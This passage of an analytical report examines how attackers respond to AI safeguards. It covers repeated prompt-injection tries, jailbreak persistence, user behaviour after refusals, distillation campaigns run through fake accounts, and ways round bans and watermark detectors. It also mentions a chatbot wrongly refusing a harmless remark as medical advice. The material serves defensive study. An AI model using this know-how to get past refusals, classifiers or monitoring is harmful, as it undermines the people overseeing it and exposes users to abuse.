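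This changes what the attacker should do, because each failure makes it more likely that he has chosen a hard scenario. In the example, his first try has a 4.7% chance of success, but after 50 failures the next try has only about a 0.25% chance. If a try costs $1 and a success is worth $1,000, he should give up after 63 failures in a row. If tries were independent and each had a 4.7% chance, he should never give up. He would do even better to switch targets early. One try at each of 100 targets would produce 4.7 successes on average, while 100 tries at a single target would have a 37% chance of producing none. When measured success falls below the prediction, attackers therefore have less reason to repeat failed attacks and more reason to look for easier targets.

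A gap in the other direction would mean that earlier tries make later ones more likely to succeed, most likely because attackers learn from their failures. If 1% of single tries worked, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed 9.6% of the time. A measured rate of 30% would suggest that later tries were much more likely to succeed than the first. A test of single tries would then make the safeguard look much stronger than it is against a persistent attacker. The effects of learning and of differences between scenarios can also cancel out, so a rate that matches the prediction doesn't prove that tries are independent.

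Not all developers publish these figures. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's May 2026 system card reported success after 1, 10 and 100 tries, while OpenAI's April card gave a single score and Google published no prompt-injection results. OpenAI's September card does report repeated tries, using 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competition. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 tries was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the tries were independent, these figures would imply single-try success rates of 0.6% and 2.1%. The real rates are probably higher, if scenarios differ as much as they seem to for the Claude models.

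Anthropic's models have also improved. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. It later called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark.

Even if every attack in a test fails, the true success rate may be above zero. The programmer Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which all 6,000 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent and equally good, the true success rate is probably below 0.05%. At a rate of 0.05%, attacks could still be profitable if a success were worth more than 2,000 times the cost of an attempt. Willison cautions that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed. He advises against using AI systems where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

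### From testers' hours to attackers who give up

Clymer and colleagues' method for turning testers' hours into an estimate of risk is part of a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a chosen limit. The safety case covers novices' projects that could cause large-scale harm.

Experts first estimate how many people start such a project each year (a) and how much damage a success would do (D). They also estimate how long people are willing to keep working and how the chance of success grows with time. The expected yearly harm is

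a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where f(t) describes how many people are willing to spend time t, and p(t) is the chance that someone who does so succeeds. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who starts. The developer calculates it with no AI assistant, with an unprotected one and with a protected one. The difference between the first and last results is the risk that the protected assistant adds.

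In the calculation, safeguards add time. If a person would need w weeks with an unprotected assistant, and getting past the safeguards takes e weeks, he needs w + e weeks to have the same chance of success. Anyone who runs out of patience before then gives up.

Suppose 100 people start a project each year, and the number still willing to continue halves every seven weeks. The project takes 30 weeks without AI and 10 with an AI assistant that has no safeguards, and everyone who finishes succeeds. Defeating the safeguards takes seven hours, as in AISI's test, and people work 40 hours a week.

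| Situation | Weeks needed | People who finish |
|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 30 | 5 |
| Unprotected assistant | 10 | 37 |
| Protected assistant, one jailbreak lasts for the whole project | 10.2 | 37 |
| Protected assistant, a new jailbreak needed every working day | 18.75 | 16 |

Spending seven hours once to find a jailbreak hardly deters anyone from a ten-week project. If the developer fixes each jailbreak within a day, finding new ones takes 350 hours over the project, and more than half of the people who would have finished give up. How quickly a developer fixes jailbreaks can therefore matter more than how hard each one is to find. In the safety case, the developer updates its models every 24 hours using jailbreaks that it has detected, found online or paid people to report. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets when their price falls to what a novice might pay.

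Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden failure, in which somebody finds a universal jailbreak that the developer can't fix. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the limit because projects take a long time. A developer who promised to restrict access within one month would have had enough time. They note that this plan would not work for attacks that take only a few days, and that all their numbers are illustrative.

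The argument depends on each person's patience being fixed in advance and unaffected by the safeguards. If patience in the example halved every 14 weeks instead of every seven, the daily fixes would reduce the number who finish from 61 to 40, a fall of 35% instead of 58%. The estimates of patience come from surveys of experts, because nobody has measured it among people who attempt such projects.

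Patience may also change during a project. Someone who has worked for 15 weeks and needs four more may well finish, even if he wouldn't have agreed to 19 weeks at the start. Another person might take one refusal as a sign that he will get caught, and quit with plenty of time left. The simulation also assumes that a newly released jailbreak doesn't change how often people start projects, although news of it could attract people who had thought the safeguards unbeatable.

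AI companies could test the assumption that patience is fixed with records of how long people continue after a refusal. Ideally, they would introduce a stricter safeguard for a random selection of accounts, or at different times in different countries. If the assumption is right, people who face the stricter safeguard will spend as much time as before and get less for it. If they compensate for failures, they will spend more time, and if refusals discourage them, they will spend less. The company would have to link new accounts to banned ones, and separate people with a harmful project from the much larger number who are curious or wrongly blocked. It would also need to find out whether those who left had given up or switched to another company's model.

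## Records of refused users and banned accounts on AI services

AI companies rarely publish records of what people do after a refusal, but researchers can use two large collections of real conversations. WildChat comes from a chatbot that was free to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a demonstration site where people could choose among many models. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used both to estimate how a refusal affects whether a user continues a conversation.

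### Comparing refused and answered requests

People who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the chatbot does, so directly comparing what users do after refusals and after answers would overstate the effect of refusals. With an older chatbot called Koala, for example, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. After Kireyev controlled for what users had asked, the difference was 3 points.

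To make a fairer comparison, he relied on the randomness in how chatbots choose their words. The same model can refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another. For instance, one request for a story based on the film *Encanto* appears word for word in ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which refused it nine times and answered it once. Refusals are therefore partly random, which makes them a partial substitute for the lottery in the Bogotá policing trial.

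One of Kireyev's methods pairs each refused conversation with an answered one that began with a very similar request. This is easy to understand but leaves out conversations that have no close match. His main method keeps every conversation and weights the answered ones by how likely the chatbot was to refuse the request, as estimated by a statistical model. If the chatbot answered a request that it had a 75% chance of refusing, that conversation counts as three. If the chance was 25%, it counts as a third of one. After weighting, the answered requests resemble the refused ones as a group. A second model predicts how likely each user was to continue, which helps correct for remaining differences.

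Kireyev counted a user as continuing if they sent another message after the chatbot's first response. He included only requests that a moderation tool rated at least slightly risky. In seven of the 13 groups large enough for a precise estimate, a refusal made users significantly less likely to continue, by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, the effect was too small or uncertain to distinguish from zero.

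The largest group had 36,410 conversations with a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which refused 5,943 of the requests. A refusal lowered the chance that the user would continue by 13.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.1 to 19.7). Kireyev's other figures imply a drop from about 27% to 14%. With a different classifier for identifying refusals, the estimate was 11.8 points. An unmeasured difference between the requests could still explain the result, but only if it more than tripled the odds of a refusal within the matched pairs.

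### The users who kept trying

Refusals seemed to make people more likely to continue in one group of 29,936 conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The conversations came from 10,130 internet addresses, mostly between June 2023 and February 2024. The model refused 2,613 requests, and refusals raised the chance that people continued by an estimated 8.2 percentage points, from about 24% to 32%.

The confidence interval runs from −5.9 to +22.2 points, so refusals may have had no effect or even discouraged people. If every conversation had come from a different person, the interval would be 6.0 to 10.3 and the result would look conclusive, but about three quarters of the conversations came from addresses that appear more than once. Accounting for these repeats made the interval more than six times as wide, which suggests that a small number of very active users had a large influence on the estimate.

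Many of these users sent the same text again. Of the 739 matched pairs, 455 began with nearly identical requests, and most pairs came from a single address. The repeated requests included jailbreak templates. After a refusal, 78% of the messages containing text repeated or escalated the request. About 17% used jailbreak tactics, compared with 5% after an answer.

Another 41% of all the messages after refusals were blank. A blank message made the model respond again, so it let users retry with almost no effort. If blank messages didn't count, only about 19% of users would have continued after a refusal, less than the 24% expected after an answer, so the apparent increase depends on them. In every other group, blank messages made up at most 5.5% of the messages after refusals.

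When Kireyev compared only conversations from different addresses, the increase shrank to 1.9 points, with an interval from −3.5 to +7.3. He concludes that the original increase came from persistent individuals rather than from GPT-3.5 Turbo itself. These users resemble the attacker who sees each result and can try again with almost no effort, but the evidence that refusals increased their attempts is weak.

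### What followed 22,000 refusals

Kireyev also had a language model classify what users wrote after refusals. The following breakdown combines those classifications with the number of refusals in the 13 groups.

| What the user did next | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| Left the conversation | 86.3% |
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 7.0% |
| Tried a jailbreak or other escalation | 2.3% |
| Sent a blank message | 1.8% |
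| Changed the subject | 1.2% |
| Complained | 1.0% |
| Something else | 0.5% |

About 11% of refusals therefore led to another try in the same conversation, far too few to cancel the effect of a safeguard. Suppose a model refuses half of all harmful requests, 11% of users try again after each refusal, and each retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt. Attempts then rise by about 6%, and successes fall by 47%, compared with 50% if nobody retried.

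Jailbreak attempts may have increased even where fewer people continued after a refusal. They made up about 20% of the follow-up messages with text after refusals and 6.5% after answers. If those averages applied to GPT-4 Turbo, 1,000 refusals would lead to about 27 jailbreak attempts and 1,000 answers to about 18. A company that counted only jailbreaks would see them rise by half while total follow-up messages fell. However, Kireyev didn't match the refused and answered requests in this comparison, and people who make requests that models usually refuse may be more inclined to try jailbreaks anyway.

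### Retries in new conversations

Someone who leaves a conversation hasn't necessarily given up. In one of the matched pairs, the same address submitted the same jailbreak template in two conversations within a month. The user left the conversation in which GPT-3.5 Turbo refused and continued the other. Kireyev's measure counts the refused conversation as a user who stopped, although that user may have started again.

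This is a particular problem in a group of 20,690 conversations with GPT-4.1 mini, where refusals had almost no effect. Kireyev's figures imply that fewer than about 2% of those users continued a conversation even after getting an answer, so refusals could hardly lower that rate. Yet 96% of the conversations came from addresses that appear more than once. These users seem to have opened a new conversation for nearly every request, and the measure can't show whether refusals led them to open more conversations.

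Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, studied 275,635 requests for stories in WildChat and linked similar ones across conversations to reconstruct how people revised them. In 94.2% of the revisions, the earlier version was in a different conversation. This figure overstates how often people start over, because the researchers left out ordinary follow-ups, such as asking the chatbot to change a detail in its story. But it does show that studying conversations one at a time can miss a great deal of repetition.

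Deshmukh and colleagues also found near-identical requests from different internet addresses and thought the most likely explanation was one person using several networks. If so, the 10,130 addresses in the GPT-3.5 Turbo group belong to fewer than 10,130 people. Some of the users Kireyev compares as different people may also be the same person, which would make the comparison a less reliable way to rule out persistence.

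About 44% of the story requests were sexually explicit or had similar content, so many of the risky requests in WildChat are probably for erotic fiction rather than help with a crime. Criminals also have good reason to avoid a service that publishes their conversations. Users of a commercial service risk losing a paid account, which could make them give up sooner than WildChat's users did.

### Harmless users and people seeking harm

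Some people who leave after a refusal take the request to another company. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support, 13 of whom had been refused, and interviewed six users. One interviewee had switched from ChatGPT to Gemini after refusals, while another came to accept that the chatbot had been right to stop. Both would appear in OpenAI's logs as people who stopped asking.

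These users weren't attacking anything. One mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. If he had rephrased his comment, an automated count could have recorded a second attempt to get around a safeguard. A stricter safeguard that wrongly refuses more people like him could therefore increase recorded attempts even if the number of attackers stayed the same.

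*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared reactions to different kinds of refusal in an experiment with 480 people. Participants read requests with an assigned motive, either harmless or malicious, and rated the responses. Vague answers that left out the useful details caused less than half the negative reaction that flat refusals did. Motive made little difference overall, but participants reacted more negatively to refusals when their assigned motive was malicious.

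The experiment measured feelings, not retries. Frustration could make someone either try again or leave, and the participants had nothing to gain from a harmful answer. Vague answers may reduce retries for a different reason, because they don't make the refusal explicit, much like the hidden results in the single-attacker models.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the reason a model gives for refusing could affect whether people change their behavior or just rephrase the request, but the paper didn't study users. It examined responses from 16 models and found that most usually justified refusals by calling the request harmful or wrong, rather than by citing company rules.

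Kireyev's results on refusal length differ by model. With GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals lowered continuation by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, short refusals raised it by an estimated 14.3 points and long ones had almost no effect, but both estimates are very uncertain. Short refusals may drive away casual users but encourage persistent ones, who lose little time by trying again.

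### Copying models through fake accounts

The largest published figures on misuse of AI services concern distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Competitors can also distill those models without permission, which requires a very large number of outputs.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation attacks on its Claude models. In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against people linked to Alibaba, according to the Taiwanese news report *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (蕃新聞, 2026). By September, it was accusing seven Chinese AI developers, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

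| Anthropic's disclosure | Accused | Fake accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
| June 2026 | People linked to Alibaba | About 25,000 | Over 28.8 million in 45 days |
| September 2026 | Alibaba, in one of several operations | Not stated | 151 million |

The number of exchanges rose almost tenfold between the first disclosure and the last, but this doesn't show that bans provoked more copying. The rows cover different companies and periods, and the Alibaba figures may overlap. Anthropic may have become better at linking accounts. Claude also improved during the year, which made its outputs more valuable to copy.

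Demand for a better model can quickly change a campaign. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges in the February disclosure. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A company that had introduced a safeguard on the same day could easily have mistaken this shift for a reaction to the safeguard.

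The number of accounts is a poor measure of a campaign's size. The accounts in the February disclosure averaged about 670 exchanges each, and those in the June disclosure about 1,150. But according to AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation*, one of the February campaigns made 3.4 million requests through hundreds of accounts, which works out to at least 3,400 requests per account.

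Bans can also increase the number of accounts without reducing the amount of copying. If a developer wants ten million exchanges for training and gets 1,000 from each account before it is banned, the developer needs 10,000 accounts. If faster bans cut this to 250 per account, the developer needs 40,000. The company that owns the model would ban four times as many accounts and lose the same amount of data. This is volume compensation by an attacker with a quota, like Simpson's spammer with his fixed income.

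Replacing banned accounts might not cost much compared with the value of the data. The median price of the few fraud offers on the marketplace where AI agents hire people was $13. At that price per account, the 25,000 accounts in the June disclosure would cost $325,000, or about one cent per exchange. To make copying unprofitable for a large developer, bans would have to come much faster or new accounts would have to become much more expensive.

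### What happened after the bans

The February and September disclosures both name DeepSeek and Moonshot. The companies may have come back after Anthropic banned their accounts, or the later disclosure may include some of the same activity.

ClawBeat reports that companies copying Claude also avoided opening their own accounts by using stolen credentials for Anthropic's service and buying transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers. A developer that buys transcripts doesn't need to send Claude any requests, so it could keep copying the model without new attempts appearing in Anthropic's records.

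Some of the accused companies could legally buy access to other leading models. 蕃新聞 cites a *Financial Times* report from July that OpenAI and Google were supplying AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, though not the most advanced models. These companies might switch providers if Claude became harder to use. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google work together through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to detect copying. This could make it harder for a banned operator to start again with a different provider.

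OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes an operation to extract the reasoning its models produce before their final answers. OpenAI traced the earliest activity to the first week of July and said it had disrupted the campaign. Anthropic's reports also describe attempts to extract reasoning from Claude, but similar targets don't show that the same people moved from one company to the other.

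In October, Anthropic published a rare estimate of a safeguard's effect. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data that copying campaigns obtain by about 90% to 99%. A Chinese news report, 杨's *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (2026), says the new safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning and make it harder to probe for that reasoning repeatedly through proxy networks. It adds that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and put the false alarm rate at below 0.1%.

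Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes this as a sharp reduction in extraction attempts. But the figure it quotes is for how much reasoning the campaigns extracted, which depends on both the number of attempts and the yield of each. That amount would fall by 90% if nine tenths of the attempts stopped and the yield of each stayed the same, but also if the campaigns made ten times as many attempts and each yielded a hundredth as much.

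The safeguards seem to have been very effective at first. The estimate doesn't show whether the campaigns ended, and the people running them may not have had time to find a way around the new methods. A company trying to copy Claude could also train on Claude's final answers, which would be less useful but wouldn't count as extracted reasoning.

### The cases that companies find and publish

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about its misuse investigation team, says the company finds cases through its detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public information, then bans the accounts involved. People who avoid detection don't appear in the records, and those who do appear may be less careful or more active than the rest.

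This makes it especially hard to tell how many banned users come back. Suppose a company bans 100 operators and 60 of them return with new accounts. If it recognizes only 15 of the 60, it will think that 85 gave up, when the real number is 40. If it then gets better at linking accounts and recognizes 45, the measured return rate will triple without any change in the operators' behavior. The operators who disguise their new accounts best will look as if the ban discouraged them.

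Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers six months of cyber operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated people, and presents only some of the cases Anthropic disrupted. Such cases can reveal new methods, but changes in their number from one report to the next would partly reflect what the company found interesting enough to include.

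A company may also have commercial or political reasons to publish a case. Anthropic competes with the developers it accuses of copying, and it addressed its June complaint to two US senators. Its figures may still be right, but outsiders can't check them without the account records. Companies also have more reason to publish a 90% fall in copying than a rise in attempts caused by a safeguard, so the published cases probably make safeguards look more effective than they are on average.

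## Which AI safeguards risk raising the number of attempts

A company that adds a safeguard rarely knows what a try costs the attacker or what he stands to gain, so it can't work out where it is on the curve in the single-attacker models. It can usually answer six simpler questions:

1. Is another try cheap?
2. Does a refusal tell the attacker what to change?
3. Is the prize large next to the cost of a try?
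4. Is a less protected substitute at hand?
5. Does each success add harm, or only the first?
6. Can the defender link failed tries to one person and punish that person?

Attackers are most likely to make more attempts when each one takes little effort, refusals help them improve the next one, and the reward is large. They are more likely to go elsewhere if they have a good substitute, and more likely to give up if attempts are punished. How much the extra attempts matter depends on whether each success adds harm. If someone wants one dangerous answer from a model, the defender cares about the chance that at least one attempt works. If someone is using the model to write scam messages, every answer can hurt another victim, so the defender also has to count the successes.

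Whether a safeguard risks raising the number of attempts sometimes depends as much on the attacker as on the safeguard. An attempt that costs $1 is expensive for a curious teenager but trivial for a gang that expects to make $100,000. The table's answers are for an attacker with a specific goal and some money and patience.

| Safeguard | Likeliest response | Risk of more attempts | Measured | Inferred |
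|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Casual users give up, determined ones rephrase or switch models | Moderate | What chat users do after a refusal | What criminals do |
| Classifier with unlimited retries | More tries until one works | High | Testers' success rates and hours | Real attackers' persistence |
| Rate limits | Waiting, or opening more accounts | Low | Use of many accounts to copy models | Effect on other misuse |
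| Account bans | Casual users give up, organized ones open new accounts | Low if accounts are expensive | Replacement of banned accounts | How many people give up |
| Identity checks and vetted access | A move to other models or other people's accounts | Low | Fraud in special-access programs | How many attackers move |
| Prompt-injection filters on agents | More tries, spread over more targets | High | Success rates in tests | Real attackers' response |
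| Patching of known jailbreaks | Better methods | Moderate | Testers' success in finding new jailbreaks | Attackers' search effort |
| AI-text detectors and watermarks | Better methods, or a move to other models | High, but mostly out of sight | Existence of rewording tools | Everything else |
| Removal of dangerous material from training | A move to other models | Low | Loss of capability | Users' response |

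### Refusals, classifiers and rate limits

Most people in the chat logs that Kireyev studied didn't rephrase a refused request, even though doing so takes seconds. People with a specific task may be more persistent. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* mentions Russian-language operators who kept seeking help with malware in a different way after ChatGPT blocked their direct requests.

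Attackers can also switch to another model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity action plan* expects criminal groups to adopt whatever tools are available, and there are many. Of the uncensored open-weight models that Lin and colleagues found on Hugging Face, 25 had more than a million downloads each, and a third of all the models had spread to other hosting sites. Downloads are a poor measure of criminal use, however, since the most popular model, with over 19 million, is a general-purpose one that came without safeguards.

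A classifier that allows unlimited retries has the same weakness as refusal training, and each block tells the attacker that the last request failed. In *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, an automated tester checks every reply for a refusal and uses the result to plan its next message.

A company can reveal less to attackers about which requests its safeguards detect. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a system that monitors for suspicious activity and temporarily cuts off access when that activity passes a threshold. Most customers who lose access don't learn which request counted against them, although the model's own refusals still give them some information. For customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to keep, the system also rejects individual requests with an error, which gives those customers immediate feedback.

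A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can make in a given time. It doesn't make each attempt less likely to work, so it gives the attacker no reason to make more of them. If 1% of attempts succeed and the service allows ten a day, an attacker needs ten days on average. The attacker can wait, or open ten accounts and cut the average to about one day.

Delays have a similar effect. According to *Safety checks*, OpenAI's guide for developers, the company may delay a response to run further checks when a user seems to be breaking its rules. A ten-second delay hardly matters to someone asking one question, but it adds almost three hours to 1,000 attempts.

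### One classifier, with and without a ban

Suppose a model's own refusals stop 90% of an attacker's tries, and the company adds a classifier that cuts his success rate from 10% to 1%. Tries cost him nothing, he sees each result, and one success is worth $1,000. In some versions of this example, the company also bans an account after five flagged tries, and every failed try is flagged. He starts with one account.

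| Defense | Average tries | Chance of success | Average spent on new accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier, no ban | 10 | 100% | $0 |
| Classifier, free retries | 100 | 100% | $0 |
| Ban only, no new accounts | 4.1 | 41% | $0 |
| Classifier and ban, no new accounts | 4.9 | 4.9% | $0 |
| Classifier and ban, new accounts cost $13 | 100 | 100% | $252 |
| Classifier and ban, new accounts cost $50 | 4.9 | 4.9% | $0 |

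When retries are free, the classifier increases attempts tenfold without preventing any successes. If the ban is added and the attacker can't get another account, the same classifier cuts attempts by half and successes by 95%. The two measures work much better together than either does alone, because the ban limits the attacker to five tries and the classifier stops most of them from succeeding.

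The last two rows depend on the price of an account. Five tries with a 1% chance each have a 4.9% chance of at least one success, so another account is worth about $49 to an attacker with a $1,000 prize. He would buy one at $13, the median fraud offer on the marketplace for AI agents, but quit at $50. Even at $13, an attacker whose prize is below about $265 would quit after losing his first account.

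A ban after five flags would also hit some honest users. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of a virologist's requests, she would have a 56% chance of losing her account within 100 requests. The company could have a person review the flags before banning anyone, or block access only temporarily. But if the attacker's access returned every week with a clean record, the block would only limit him to five tries a week, or 100 in about 20 weeks.

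### Bans, identity checks and vetted access

Companies already combine classifiers with bans. When a business that builds on OpenAI's models repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off access. It recommends that businesses attach an identifier to each of their users so that it can block one person instead of everyone. It also warns businesses that these blocks work only if a blocked user can't simply open another account.

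OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that when the company bans a user who may be planning violence, it can also ban the person's other accounts and take steps to detect and stop new ones, and that it refers some cases to the police. In August 2026, OpenAI blocked new registrations when it banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Cambodia, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

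Organized operators make it hard to tell who is opening an account. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reported that the banned users had used VPNs to disguise their locations. In the campaigns to copy Claude, Anthropic found that a new account replaced each banned one. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Bans probably stop casual users, but this evidence shows that bans alone don't stop a well-funded operation.

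Identity checks make it harder to open an account and to get around a ban. They should reduce attempts, because a person has only one real identity to lose. Attackers will most likely respond by using someone else's identity or another company's model. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* lists fraudulent registration as one reason the trade in discounted AI access thrives, though Okta sells identity checks and so has an interest in making that claim.

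Vetted access gives people another reason to try to pass the vetting. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program, for example, gives approved security workers more permissive models. OpenAI limits each approval to a particular person or service, project and model. Approved researchers no longer need a jailbreak for legitimate work, so the program should also reduce jailbreak attempts by honest users.

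But special access is worth stealing. Anthropic found that fraudsters most often exploited its access routes for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, and it tightened verification on all of them. OpenAI seems to expect attackers to hijack vetted accounts, since its *Advanced Account Security* says individuals who use its most permissive cyber models must have stronger account protection from June 1, 2026.

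### Prompt-injection filters, patches and detectors

A prompt-injection filter is meant to catch hidden instructions before an AI agent follows them. The attacker usually doesn't need an account with the AI company, so there may be nobody to ban. One web page can attack every agent that reads it without further work by the attacker, and each agent that follows the instructions can harm a different user.

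These conditions are much like those for spam, so attackers are likely to make more attempts. Repeated-attempt tests on Claude models suggest that attackers would do best to spread those attempts over many targets, but this is an inference from the tests rather than a record of what real attackers do.

Limiting what a deceived agent can do may help more than adding another filter, because it reduces what an attacker gains when a hidden instruction gets past existing filters. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises developers to check each proposed action against approved limits, ask a person about doubtful ones, and block the action if no review is available.

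Patching a known jailbreak destroys the value of the work that went into it. People who relied on the jailbreak have to find another, buy one or quit. Faster patching should lead them to put in less effort, as faster repair does in Majumdar and Chavan's model. The UK AI Security Institute's testers kept finding new jailbreaks after earlier fixes, but they are specialists whose job is to keep looking, and criminals may give up sooner.

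The patches also have to work and last. Majumdar and Chavan point out that a company can correctly identify an attack without having an effective fix for it, and that further training can undo earlier protection. If each fix has only a 50% chance of working, repairing a given set of flaws takes about twice as long.

Some AI-text detectors look for a watermark, a pattern that a developer builds into a model's text so that software can recognize it. If the detector is public, a student could check ten versions of an essay and hand in one that passes. If each version has a 10% chance of passing, the student has a 65% chance of finding at least one that does. The university would receive only one essay, so its records would not show the extra tries.

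A detector that only the university can use would take away that feedback. The university also knows its students' names and can punish them, which should discourage some cheating. A website that publishes thousands of AI-written pages faces no comparable penalty and might publish more. An obvious way to avoid a watermark is to use a model without one. The market for rewording tools shows that some people invest in better methods, but the rest of this judgment is inferred.

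### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Most of these safeguards don't constrain people who run their own copies of an open-weight model, and the developer can't patch those copies. But the developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model lacks some knowledge instead of refusing to share it. Rephrasing a request is then less useful, because the model may not know the answer.

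The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026, and compared the result with a version trained with that material. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Open-weight model | Share of tasks solved |
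|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker with many possible targets would lose only about one success in ten. He could make up for that by attacking 12% more targets, or recover about half of the lost score by switching to DeepSeek's model. The loss is small enough that many attackers might do neither. An attacker could also retrain the model on the missing material, though that takes data and more skill than using a jailbreak.

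Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training. That training raised the hacking score by 48 percentage points with the cuts and would have raised it by 57 without them, so the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the gain.

Moonshot's cuts may help mainly by supporting other companies' safeguards. Among the open models in the table, the best score available to an attacker is now 85.7% instead of 90.5%. If Moonshot had left the material in, its model would have become the best substitute for anyone whom a closed model refused or banned. DeepSeek's model limits the benefit, which would be larger if every developer of strong open models made similar cuts.

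Kimi K3 shows why refusals alone would not have been enough. In tests by the US standards agency NIST, K3 scored 32% on a benchmark for developing cyberattacks, higher than the previous best open-weight model. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

Models stronger than K3 were available, but only with safeguards. On 41 tasks involving a part of the Chrome browser, K3 never succeeded in running arbitrary code, while the strongest models in the comparison did so on 20 tasks on average. The testers had turned off the safeguards on the American closed models, but the public versions keep them on. An attacker in mid-2026 therefore often had to choose between a stronger model he had to jailbreak and a weaker one he didn't. The stronger model's advantage limits how much effort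 he would put into jailbreaking it.

### What defenders gain from failed attempts

A rise in attempts may be a good sign. Each failure takes up the attacker's time and gives the defender another chance to notice him and learn how he works, so harm can fall substantially even as attempts increase.

Suppose an attempt takes the attacker no money or effort and he sees each result, but each failed attempt has a 1% chance of leading the defender to him, and the defender then stops him for good.

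| Chance that one try works | Average tries | Chance that he succeeds before the defender stops him |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 92% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91 | 9% |

As the safeguard improves, attempts increase tenfold and successes fall by 90%. Without detection, he would always succeed eventually.

A failed request can expose a user's other activities. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes how ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user had also asked it to edit status reports, which described a much wider set of covert operations. If the user had moved to an open-weight model after the refusal, OpenAI would have had nothing further to find.

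A high volume of requests also helps defenders recognize an attack. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis, which looks harmless by itself, but whose purpose becomes clear when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronized patterns, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers. Anthropic also detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

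Failed attempts are of limited use for improving safeguards, because the company already stops those attacks. They help most when they lead investigators to the same person's other requests, some of which may have worked. The company can then fix whatever let those through. Majumdar and Chavan note that learning from a real incident can prevent a repeat but comes too late to prevent the first harm.

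### When the extra attempts do harm

More attempts can produce more alerts than reviewers can check. Suppose a classifier flags 5,000 honest requests a day, 100 attackers add ten flags each, and reviewers can check at most 6,000 flags a day. If each attacker makes 100 flagged attempts a day after the classifier is improved, reviewers face 15,000 flags and can check only 40% of them.

Reviewers still check about 40 flags from each persistent attacker, so those attackers are easy to find. But someone who makes a single serious attempt now has a 60% chance that nobody reviews it, so the flood of flags mainly protects attackers other than the persistent ones. Software that groups flags by person would solve much of this problem, provided it can identify which flags come from the same person.

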